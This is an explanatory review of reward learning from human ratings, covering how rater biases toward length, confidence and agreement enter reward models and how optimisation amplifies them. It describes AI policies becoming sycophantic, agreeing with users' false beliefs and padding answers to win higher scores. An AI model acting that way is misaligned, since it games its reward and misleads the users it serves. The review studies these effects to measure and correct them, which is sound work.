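# Hidden and explicit models of rater bias in reward learning

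## How is a reward model built from ratings, and where does rater bias enter?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when nobody can write a formula for a good answer, such as a clear explanation or a tactful reply, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. It is a standard stage in turning a language model, which only continues the text it receives, into an assistant that answers questions. The information about quality at this stage comes from the raters, and it includes habits of judgment they might reject if someone pointed them out.

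### From ratings to a trained policy

In Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the process starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. The model writes two answers to a prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The rater may be a paid worker, an ordinary user of a chat product, or another AI model. Some interfaces also ask how much better the winner is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers commonly keep only which answer won. Both answers may be wrong, in which case the rater has only picked the less bad one.

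Next comes the reward model, a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is usually a copy of the same language model with a small extra layer on the end, which converts the model's internal state after the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a score. Fitting it requires some assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the difference in scores:

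P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β(r(A) − r(B))), where logistic(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r is the score, and β describes the rater's reliability. When β is 1, two answers with equal scores each win half the time, an answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and an answer that leads by three points wins 95% of the time.

Fitting means adjusting the reward model to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each rated pair, the training loss is −log logistic(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). This is close to zero when the chosen answer scores far above the rejected one, and it grows when the order is wrong. Only gaps between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer's score would not change any prediction. The loss includes the rater's choice but not the reason for it.

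In the last step developers train the policy, the model that writes the answers. It answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the results, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Pushed too far, this goes off the rails. Lambert lists repeated text, sudden switches of language, and mathematical reasoning that reads well and ends in a wildly wrong answer. Developers therefore charge the policy for moving away from its starting point, so that it maximises

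average score − (1/η) × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and it is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability. A high optimisation strength η makes the penalty for moving away from the starting model small, which pushes the policy hard towards high scores. (Many papers write η or its inverse as β, but that β is unrelated to the one in the choice formula.) The best policy under this objective is the starting model with its high-scoring answers made more likely, regardless of why they scored highly.

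### What β assumes about raters

β is called the rationality parameter. When β is zero, the rater picks at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability of picking the higher-reward answer approaches one. In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) showed that the same rule applies to much more than ratings. A person who demonstrates a task, corrects a robot's arm or switches the robot off is also choosing from a set of options, with a probability that rises exponentially with reward. A comparison is the case with two options. They also justified the exponential form: if we know only how far people's choices fall short of the best available reward on average, the rule is the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds no further assumptions. A larger shortfall corresponds to a smaller β.

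Much work on reward learning leaves β out, which is equivalent to setting it to 1. This makes little difference when the reward model's scale is free, because doubling every score and halving β gives the same predicted choices. For the same reason, researchers cannot estimate β from choices alone. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that estimating it requires a calibration reward, a case where the experimenter already knows what the rater is trying to pick.

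In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) ran that calibration with simulated raters in small grid worlds. They had the raters give feedback based on a known reward, fitted β (the rater's assumed reliability) to the responses, and then used the fitted value to infer rewards that the learner did not know. When the feedback was noisy, the fitted β worked clearly better than the default of 1. Overestimating a rater's reliability did more harm than underestimating it, because each time a rater makes a poor choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A learner that sets β too high can therefore reject the true reward because of a few mistakes.

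β describes only how often a rater errs. With any positive β, the formula assumes that the rater picks the better answer more than half the time, so it cannot represent a rater who tends to prefer the worse one. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that a fixed β treats departures from the true reward as uniform random noise, when real departures are often systematic. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β improved inference even with systematically biased raters, but a lower β only gives those raters' choices less weight and does not change the direction of their bias. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of limited rationality than this one.

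### Error, bias and taste

Rater bias is a systematic gap between a rater's choices and their true preference, meaning what they would choose with full information and careful thought. For example, a rater shows bias if they pick the more confident of two answers without checking either, and would reverse the choice after checking. Random errors, such as clicking the wrong button or guessing at the end of a long shift, fall on both sides and average out over enough ratings. Differences in taste are not bias either. One rater may like a warm tone and another bluntness, and if they would still disagree after any amount of reflection, neither is mistaken.

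Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not bias. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers working conditions that change raters' state for a sustained period, so that their labels reflect that state rather than a stable judgment of the answers. This can shift the aggregate ratings even when every rater works independently. The paper fairly describes this as a plausible and testable source of distortion.

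There is better evidence that inconsistent ratings contain more than random error. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two collections of human ratings, PRISM and PluriHarms. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. If those annotators had held the same opinions as the others and their ratings had only varied more at random, removing them should have made the averages steadier without shifting them so far in one direction. This does not show which set of averages was closer to what people would think on reflection, since consistent annotators can share a bias too.

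The same authors point out another limitation of consistency checks. If one annotator reads "helpful" as informative and another reads it as emotionally supportive, each can repeat their own ratings month after month. Their disagreement then looks like a difference in taste, though they were answering different questions. A steady bias would also pass the test, so asking people twice can expose guesswork but cannot distinguish bias from taste.

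The definition of bias also assumes that a true preference exists. Horter and colleagues explicitly assume that people have true preferences, which cognitive biases may hide. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this for some of the data. They cite a 1964 study of public opinion by Philip Converse, in which people who answered the same political question months apart gave answers that were close to random, as if many had no settled view. If so, some ratings have no true preference behind them for the rater to deviate from or for a learner to recover. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that stable preferences probably lie behind many ordinary comparisons, particularly where one answer is clearly better. The doubt applies most to contested questions of harm, politics and values.

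Even in ordinary cases, it can be hard to tell whether a rater's preference for a longer answer reflects bias or good judgment. For a question about how to sleep better, Lambert compares an early model's single sentence (regular bedtime, no late caffeine, a dark room) with a modern answer that gives steps for tonight, daily habits and advice on when to see a clinician. The longer answer contains more that a poor sleeper could use, so a rater may have excellent reasons to pick it. But Lambert also observes that longer answers can feel more thorough or trustworthy to people who judge them quickly, and that some evaluation systems now correct for length because developers were winning comparisons by making their models wordier. A rater who picks the longer answer each time may be rewarding useful detail on one prompt and padding on the next. To tell which, we would need to know how the rater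 would choose after reading both answers properly, and a rating does not record that.

### A padded answer, worked through

Suppose β is 1 and a short, correct answer has a true reward of 1.0. A second answer makes the same point but adds 200 tokens of filler, which lowers its true reward to 0.6.

An unbiased rater picks the padded answer with probability logistic(0.6 − 1.0) = logistic(−0.4), or 40%. These picks are random errors, which are common here because the two answers are fairly close in quality.

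A rater who is swayed by length might in effect add 0.3 for every 100 extra tokens. The padded answer then gains 0.6, so the rater treats it as worth 1.2 and picks it, though it is the worse answer, with probability logistic(1.2 − 1.0) = logistic(0.2), or 55%. Unreliability alone could not produce this result, because lowering β towards zero with the true rewards unchanged raises the padded answer's probability from 40% to at most 50%.

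Adding raters makes the problem worse when they share the bias. Suppose 101 people judge the pair independently and the majority decides. If each has the unbiased rater's 40% chance of choosing the padded answer, the padded answer wins about 2% of the time. If each has the biased rater's 55% chance, it wins about 84% of the time, and a larger panel would bring that closer to 100%.

Fitting a standard reward model to many choices by the biased rater produces the gap between the two scores that makes a 55% share most probable. That gap is 0.2 in favour of the padded answer, the sum of a true difference of −0.4 and a length bonus of +0.6. If the reward model began with the correct gap of −0.4, training would move it toward +0.2, because that lowers the average loss from 0.733 to 0.688. The biased score is right by the standard of the fitting procedure because it predicts the ratings better.

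Rater bias enters when the rater chooses, before the reward model is fitted, so more data or a better model doesn't remove it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal case, with unlimited ratings and a reward model free to assign any score. When raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry form, as they do here, the fitted reward reproduces the choice probabilities exactly, including any systematic bias. Real reward models have finite data and limited capacity, so they reproduce the bias imperfectly, and a better fit reproduces it more closely.

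### One score or two

The ordinary reward model therefore contains a model of the rater's weaknesses that no one deliberately built. It scores the padded answer at 1.2, up to a constant that is the same for every answer. The score has no separate term for length, so a developer cannot tell from it that half is a bonus for filler. This is the implicit design, and the rater tendencies included in the score make up an implicit rater-bias model.

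The explicit design, a bias-aware preference learner, keeps separate estimates of each answer's true reward, r, and of how much the answer biases the rater, b. It predicts the rater's choice from their sum, r + b.

| | Short answer | Padded answer | Padded minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward (r) | 1.0 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| Length bonus (b) | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |
| What the implicit design stores | 1.0 | 1.2 | +0.2 |
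| What the explicit design stores | 1.0 and 0 | 0.6 and 0.6 | −0.4 and +0.6 |

The two designs predict this rater equally well, since both assign 55% to the padded answer. They differ in what they provide for training the policy. The implicit design provides only the sum, so a policy trained on it gains by padding. The explicit design, if it has split the two parts correctly, lets a developer read the length bonus, decide that it is a bias, and train the policy on r alone, which scores the short answer 0.4 higher.

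A separate model of rater bias lets a developer discount a rater's weaknesses, but it also records what sways that rater. Does keeping this record make a trained system more or less likely to exploit human judgment?

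## Which rater tendencies do standard reward models pick up?

The worked example assumed a rater who favoured long answers. Researchers have to measure how much length, confidence and agreement influence real raters. They then have to measure how much the same features affect reward models' scores, because a model's biases can differ from those of the people who supplied the ratings.

### Length

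People tend to score longer answers higher when length varies naturally. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had crowdworkers score summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5. Scores rose with length until the answers became repetitive. On its own this is weak evidence of bias, since a longer how-to guide may contain more of the steps.

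A better test lengthens an answer without improving it. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such tests from counterfactual pairs, which are two versions of one answer that differ mainly in a single feature. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to make an answer longer and change nothing else. Because a rewrite can also alter the wording unintentionally, they then had GPT-4o shorten the long version, and compared the two rewrites instead of using the original. They made 100 pairs for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

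Three people and four reward models judged each pair. The reward models were all trained on the same collection of 80,000 preference pairs. The paper reports skew, which is how often a judge picks the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often a reward model's pick differs from the people's majority verdict. The target for a reward model's skew is the people's skew rather than 50%, because people may have good reasons to like lists or dislike jargon.

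In the paper's current version, when the extra length was padding, people preferred the longer answer in 33.7% of pairs, while the reward models scored it higher in 60.1%. Only 89 of the 100 pairs produced a clear human verdict, so the human figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, which is too little to account for the 26-point gap.

Newer reward models behave differently. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older one built on the language model DeBERTa. One of the Skywork models led the leaderboard of RewardBench2, a standard test of reward models. For each school maths question, Fein and colleagues prepared a wrong answer of about 184 words and two correct answers, one of about 171 words and one padded to about 477. A reward model with no length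 bias would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer was short or padded.

| Reward model | Short correct answer beats wrong answer | Padded correct answer beats wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

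The older model performed no better than chance unless the correct answer was also the long one. The other four are biased against long answers. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward verbosity, and Fein and colleagues think this caused the opposite bias. Penalizing padding is reasonable, but the Allen Institute's model chose a wrong answer over a padded correct one 44% of the time.

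Even this pattern depends on the test. On the wider mix of prompts in RewardBench2, the same four newer models tended to score longer answers higher, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. Quality probably explains some of this correlation, because the answers differ in quality as well as length. Still, any claim that reward models favor long answers should specify the model and the kind of question.

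### Confidence

A confident tone makes raters miss more mistakes. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues had language models answer in several styles, using instructions hidden from the crowdworkers. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, and the researchers checked a subset of the answers themselves. In the ordinary style, crowdworkers reported factual errors in 4.3% of answers and the researchers found them in 20.3%. In the assertive style, the researchers found more errors (24.6%) and the crowdworkers reported fewer (2.2%). In a cautious style, the two rates were much closer, at 12.5% and 7.1%.

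Crowdworkers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers, and many probably went by how the answer sounded. The paper acknowledges that its authors' own labels are not strictly unbiased, but only a very large error in those labels could explain an elevenfold difference.

Factual errors that crowdworkers did notice lowered an answer's overall score surprisingly little. In an earlier experiment with 900 answers, one group marked ten kinds of error while another gave overall scores. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Overall scores also rose with perceived assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), although this may be partly because good answers sound more assertive.

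The crowdworkers also had trouble separating criteria. When they were deliberately shown answers to a different question, they marked them as less factually accurate, even though an off-topic statement can still be true. Asking raters directly about accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee that they will judge accuracy.

Fein and colleagues tested reward models by adding a short hedge, saying that the writer was not entirely sure, to the start of answers from four question-and-answer benchmarks. A sensible judge would rank an unhedged correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one, and an unhedged wrong one. The reward models tended to reverse the last two. On multiple-choice maths questions, the four newer models preferred the hedged wrong answer to the unhedged wrong one less than 6% of the time.

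Hedging a correct answer also made the reward models less likely to score it above a wrong one, by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9 points for the older DeBERTa model to 31 for the smallest Skywork model. Even on maths questions where the newer models had ranked the answers wrongly, they scored the unhedged version of the correct answer higher than the hedged one more than 99% of the time, so their preference for directness did not reflect their own confidence in the answer.

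This looks like the raters' weakness, but the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Hosking and colleagues changed the whole tone of an answer and counted missed errors, whereas Fein and colleagues added one phrase and didn't ask people to judge the same pairs. The closest comparison is for jargon, which can also make an answer sound expert and seems to influence people's choices less than reward models' choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people chose the jargon-heavy version in 20.9% of pairs and reward models chose it in 47.5%. Hosking and colleagues also found that complex language made no significant difference to how many factual errors crowdworkers reported.

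### Agreement

The classic evidence on agreement comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's ratings data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression, which has one readable weight per feature, to predict the raters' choices from those features alone. It was right in 71.3% of new cases, about as accurate as an opaque reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

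Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which response raters preferred, though not always the best. Raters also tended to prefer truthful responses. No feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

Sharma and colleagues wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception, and compared answers that corrected the user with answers that agreed persuasively. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeable answer higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation higher than the agreeable answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it favored the agreeable answer 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also generally preferred the explained correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

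That experiment is closer to a test of persuasion than of flattery. The crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions and could not look anything up, and each agreeable answer was selected from 4,096 drafts. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) is a larger study of how agreement affects the person who receives it, covering 11 language models and about 2,400 participants. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, but they still rated its answers as better and trusted it more. If users like these supply the ratings, the ratings will favour answers that leave those users worse off.

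*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreeing with a user who is right is correct. Preference data should therefore not be assumed to consist largely of votes for flattery. The researchers used a language model to grade 41,783 examples from three collections of human ratings on how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. On labelled test cases, the grader matched human judgments about 92% of the time.

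Raters preferred the more agreeable answer slightly more often than the less agreeable one. In Anthropic's data, which Sharma and colleagues had used, the preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which samples raters from five countries. Much of the gap came from cases where the user had made a valid point. For valid factual claims, it was above 14 points in both Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena.

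For invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena voters, who were picking a favourite for themselves, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, who were taking part in a study of differing values, slightly preferred the less agreeable one. How strongly raters lean towards agreement therefore depends a good deal on who they are and what they were asked to do, and it would be a mistake to treat one figure as true of people in general.

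The evidence on reward models is also mixed. Fein and colleagues took the questions that a reward model answered correctly on its own and added a message in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The share of cases in which the reward model then favored the user's answer ranged from 24% for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model to 63% for DeBERTa. The Allen Institute's model is much newer than DeBERTa but did only slightly better, at 58%.

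On the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The reward models still disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of those pairs. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since a majority of three people is a rough guide to opinion. But it also means that a reward model can favor sycophantic responses about as often as people do and still favor them on pairs where most people don't.

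AI raters favoured sycophantic answers more than the reward models did. When Bharadwaj and colleagues asked three commercial language models to judge the same pairs, they picked the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time. Instructions to an AI judge can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as empathy and supportiveness into grading criteria, then trained a small model to score well on them. Criteria that emphasised these values produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played them down. However, they had searched for values likely to cause problems, and values picked at random had effects in both directions.

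### Position, house style and formatting

Length, confidence and agreement might plausibly sway raters, but Fein and colleagues also found two biases that are harder to trace to raters. The first involves the order of a question's answer options. They moved the correct answer between positions A, B, C and D and checked whether each reward model still identified it. DeBERTa strongly favoured the last option. The newer models generally did better when the correct answer came first than when it came last, and the effect was largest on maths questions.

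The second is a preference for text that resembles the output of particular language models. Fein and colleagues measured this by comparing how probable each answer was under one language model with how probable it was under a panel of nine others. An answer that is unusually probable under Qwen2.5-7B, for instance, reads like something Qwen2.5-7B would write. They correlated this measure with the reward across 4,800 answers. Most correlations were weak, around 0.1 in size on average, but all five reward models gave higher scores to Qwen2.5-7B's style, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37.

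This second finding is less certain than the first because the test did not hold content fixed. Qwen-like answers may have scored well partly because they were better. If the effect is real, it could have arisen even if no rater favored answers for being Qwen-like. A reward model could learn it from training data in which one family of language models happened to write many of the winning answers.

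Very little data can create this sort of bias. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), Zhang, Xiong and colleagues gave a reward model a marked preference for a particular format, such as bold text or lists, by adding biased examples that made up less than 1% of its training data. In a collection of 80,000 pairs, that would be fewer than 800 pairs, which a developer who looked at the average rater would hardly notice.

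### What a simple correction can remove

Fein and colleagues also tried to take the biases out of finished reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, its internal state. The method averages this state over examples that have a feature, such as padding, and subtracts the average over matching examples that lack it. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that stands for the feature. For any new answer with internal state h, the correction removes the part of h that lies along p:

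corrected h = h − α(p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the state extends in the padding direction, and α sets how much of that to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. The reward model then computes its score from the corrected state as usual.

The correction worked well for length in most cases. The Allen Institute's model had preferred the padded correct answer to the wrong one 56.2% of the time, and the correction raised this to 75.5%, close to its accuracy with short answers. DeBERTa fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, which is also a success in a sense, because it had been rewarding length rather than correct maths. One of the Skywork models barely changed. The average penalty for hedging a correct answer fell from 22.6 points to almost nothing, and the effect of option order shrank for some models.

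The corrections appear to reduce general ability only slightly. With all of them combined, average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. This was within the paper's limit of a five-point drop, but that limit was lenient, because about five points separate the first and fifth models on the leaderboard. When each reward model chose the best of 64 answers to new maths questions, average accuracy rose slightly with the corrections, from 62.1% to 62.8%, but nearly all of the gain came from DeBERTa rather than the newer models. Training a policy against a corrected reward is a harder test, and corrections can fail it.

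The correction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues labeled answers with low, medium or high confidence and measured how well reward models' preference for high confidence correlated with the answers being correct. At full strength, the correction raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama. Skywork-Llama's preferences had already matched correctness fairly well, so it needed a weaker correction or none.

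The method worked poorly on the tendency to agree with users. On one benchmark, it reduced how often the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model accepted a user's wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But when the reward model was wrong and the user was right, its acceptance of the user's suggestion also fell, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that Fein and colleagues removed seems to represent agreement in general, with no separate direction for misplaced agreement. They trained a simple classifier to distinguish warranted from misplaced agreement using the model's internal state, but it did little better than chance for most models. The method also worked poorly on house style, because no single direction captured it.

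The biases that people most readily recognise as superficial are therefore easier to remove. Agreement with the user is harder to correct because it is a fault only when the user is wrong, and a correction that doesn't take the question into account can't separate those cases from the rest.

### Copied bias and added bias

A reward model's bias can include both bias copied from its raters, or copied bias, and anything on top of that, or added bias. In the ideal case that Shapira and colleagues analysed, the model only copies its raters, including their faults. The counterfactual pairs give a rough way to tell copied and added bias apart, because people and reward models judged the same answers.

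| Feature | How often people chose the version with more of it | How often reward models did |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | well below the reward models | about 61% |
| List formatting | about the same as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower than people |

The reward models appear to have copied human preferences on list formatting closely, and they disagreed with the human majority on only about 13% of those pairs. But they favoured length, jargon and vagueness much more than people did. The people in this experiment mildly disliked padding, so a reward model that copied them would have slightly penalised it.

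The people in the experiment did not label the training data, so the reward models may have learned the preferences of a different group. Bharadwaj and colleagues checked this by examining 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer in a pair used a list, that answer won 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. The training labels therefore favor both features, and they probably account for some of the reward models' bias toward jargon.

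A simple bias toward length in the training labels can't explain the reward models' preference for it. The correlation between extra length and being chosen was 0.67 for the reward models but −0.09 for people judging the counterfactual pairs, and the training labels showed a similarly weak relationship.

A reward model can add bias by generalizing too broadly from sound ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe how this could happen with agreement. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will be right to prefer answers that agree with the users, but the reward model may learn that agreement is good in general. It could then become sycophantic even if every rating were free of bias.

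The language model that a reward model is built from also matters. Fein and colleagues tested three Skywork models that were trained with the same pipeline but started from different language models. They accepted a user's wrong suggestion 24%, 31% and 43% of the time. Differences between raters can't explain this spread, but ability may explain part of it, since the smallest model accepted wrong suggestions most often.

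A remedy that models only the rater misses errors from other sources. The explicit design in the previous section splits the score into a true reward r and a rater bias b. A real reward model's score is closer to r + b + e, where e is the error added by the choice of training data, the fitting and the starting model. Subtracting a perfect estimate of b leaves r + e. In the worked example, the padded answer's true reward was 0.4 below the short one's. If e adds 0.5 for padding, the padded answer still scores 0.1 higher after the developer removes the rater's length bonus exactly.

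A bias-aware learner can also have this problem, because its estimate of r usually comes from a neural network, which can learn the same false patterns from a limited sample. Estimating b from the bias of an ordinary reward model would also be a mistake, because it would attribute e to the raters. On the counterfactual pairs, it would lead us to conclude that people like padding when they mostly chose against it.

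Reducing e requires different data or a different way of fitting. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed the data, without modelling the rater. They took training pairs in which neither answer had an unwanted feature (padding, jargon or vagueness), rewrote the losing answer to include it, and trained the reward models further on the new pairs. With 1,500 such pairs across the three features, the rate of choosing the longer answer fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, and the rate for jargon fell from 47.5% to just over 23%, close to the human figure.

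The treatment did require knowing which way people leaned. When they applied it to sycophancy, which the reward models already chose slightly less often than people did, disagreement with the human majority went from 40.6% to 44.4%. With 100 pairs, that rise could easily be chance, but there was no sign of improvement. A developer therefore needs people's judgments on controlled pairs as well as the reward model's, because the reward model's score alone cannot show how much of a bias came from the raters.

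## How does a policy come to exploit a bias that nobody wrote down?

A bias in a reward model reaches users when developers train a policy on the scores, or use the scores to choose among the policy's answers. Neither step requires the policy to understand the rater or plan anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes incentive from intent. A system has an incentive to behave in some way if the behaviour raises its reward during training. It has intent if it reasons or plans about how the behaviour serves an objective. A policy can act on an incentive without intent, because training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common, whatever produced them. It can also fail to act on an incentive, for instance if training stops early or the policy never tries the behaviour.

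### How optimisation multiplies a small advantage

If the policy could take any form at all, the best one under the training objective, average score minus a KL penalty, would give each answer y the probability

π(y) = π_base(y) × exp(η r(y)) / Z

Here π_base is the base model, r is the reward model's score, η is the optimisation strength, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Optimisation multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Real training algorithms only approximate this.

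Suppose a user states a false belief. The base model agrees in 30% of its answers and corrects the user in the other 70%. The reward model scores every agreeing answer 0.5 higher than every correction. The odds of agreement start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and optimisation multiplies them by exp(0.5η). At η = 1 the odds rise to 0.71, so the policy agrees in 41% of its answers. At η = 4 they rise to 3.17, and it agrees in 76%.

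With β set to 1, a reward model would learn a gap of 0.5 from people who choose the agreeing answer over the correction 62% of the time, so a gap of this size doesn't require extreme raters.

| Optimisation strength (η) | Agreement, if the base model agrees 30% of the time | Agreement, if the base model agrees 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1% |
| 1 | 41% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 76% | 7% |
| 12 | 99% | 80% |

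Shapira and colleagues point out that optimisation has little to amplify when the base model is confident of the facts, whatever the user believes. In the table, this confidence protects the policy well at η = 4 but poorly at η = 12. Only an answer that the base model never writes keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

They also prove a general rule. Let g(y) be 1 if an answer shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Then

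change in the behaviour's rate = Cov(g(y), exp(η r(y))) / Z

where the covariance is taken over the base model's answers. It is positive when the behaviour and high reward tend to occur together. The proof is short. The behaviour's new rate is the base-model average of g × exp(ηr), divided by Z, and Z is itself the base-model average of exp(ηr). Subtracting the old rate leaves the covariance over Z. In the example at η = 1, the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (1.65 − 1) = 0.136 and Z is 1.19, which gives the 11-point rise from 30% to 41%.

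The same rule applies to padding, jargon or a confident tone. It depends only on which features accompany high scores, so a behaviour can spread even if it has no effect on the score itself. If the base model's highest-scoring answers are also its most confident, optimisation will make the policy's answers more confident.

### Average gaps and extreme answers

When η is small, exp(ηr) is close to 1 + ηr, so by this rule the behaviour grows if the base model's answers that show it have a higher average score than those that don't. A developer can check this mean-gap condition before training by sampling answers from the base model, sorting them by whether they show the behaviour, and comparing the two groups' average scores.

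Strong optimisation can reverse the result, because exponential weighting lets a few very high scores outweigh everything else. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% score 5. Agreeing answers average only 0.05, so the mean gap favours correction. At η = 0.5, the share of agreeing answers falls from 30% to 22%. At η = 2, it rises to 93%, and nearly all of those answers are the kind that scored 5. A developer who measured sycophancy only under mild optimisation would have thought that training was reducing it.

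Best-of-N, which draws N answers and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, has a similar rule:

change in the behaviour's rate = N × Cov(g(y), U(y)^(N−1))

U(y) is the share of the base model's answers that score no higher than y. With N = 16, an answer at the 99th percentile gets about four times the weight of one at the 90th. Because only rank matters, a tiny bonus can have a large effect when little else separates the answers. In the 30% example, an agreeing answer wins whenever at least one of the N drafts agrees, whether the bonus is 0.5 or 0.05. That happens 51% of the time with two drafts, 76% with four and 94% with eight. If the drafts differed widely in quality, a bonus of 0.05 would rarely decide the winner.

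### From raters' choices to a reward gap

The gap in reward exists before optimisation, which then amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues trace the gap to comparisons in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model and the data are unlimited, the mean gap in reward equals the average, over these pairs, of the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. A real reward model can also introduce a gap that doesn't come from raters' preferences, as when reward models favoured padding that people disliked. Optimisation amplifies that gap in the same way.

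A reward model can score agreement lower than correction on average even when raters choose agreement more often, because averaging log-odds gives heavy defeats more weight than narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but its average log-odds of winning is about −0.09, so its average reward is slightly lower.

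When choices don't fit Bradley-Terry, rater bias still predicts the direction of the gap if it is large compared with the reward model's error on these pairs. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers where the error is large enough to reverse the direction. The raters' average log-odds favour agreement by 0.316, but the best-fitting reward favours correction by 0.066.

Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture, but did not test, that training on users' ratings of their own conversations produces more sycophancy than training on independent raters. Chatbot Arena voters lean strongly towards agreement on invalid moral and personal claims,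 which fits the conjecture, but they also differ from paid raters in other ways.

### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models have such a gap, using factual questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first reply. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that stuck to the facts. They scored these with three public reward models of roughly 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The proportion was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. On the remaining prompts, mild optimisation should make a policy less sycophantic.

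In best-of-N sampling with a separate language model, sycophancy rose with N on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. The same language model was also more sycophantic after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, though this is a single before-and-after comparison.

These results are stronger evidence for the predicted direction than for agreement as the cause. The researchers obtained the two sets of answers by giving the model different instructions, and did not control for length or sentiment. The agreeing answers may have been more encouraging or less hedged, and reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores. A policy optimised on such scores would become more sycophantic either way, but to correct the reward, a developer would need to know which feature was responsible.

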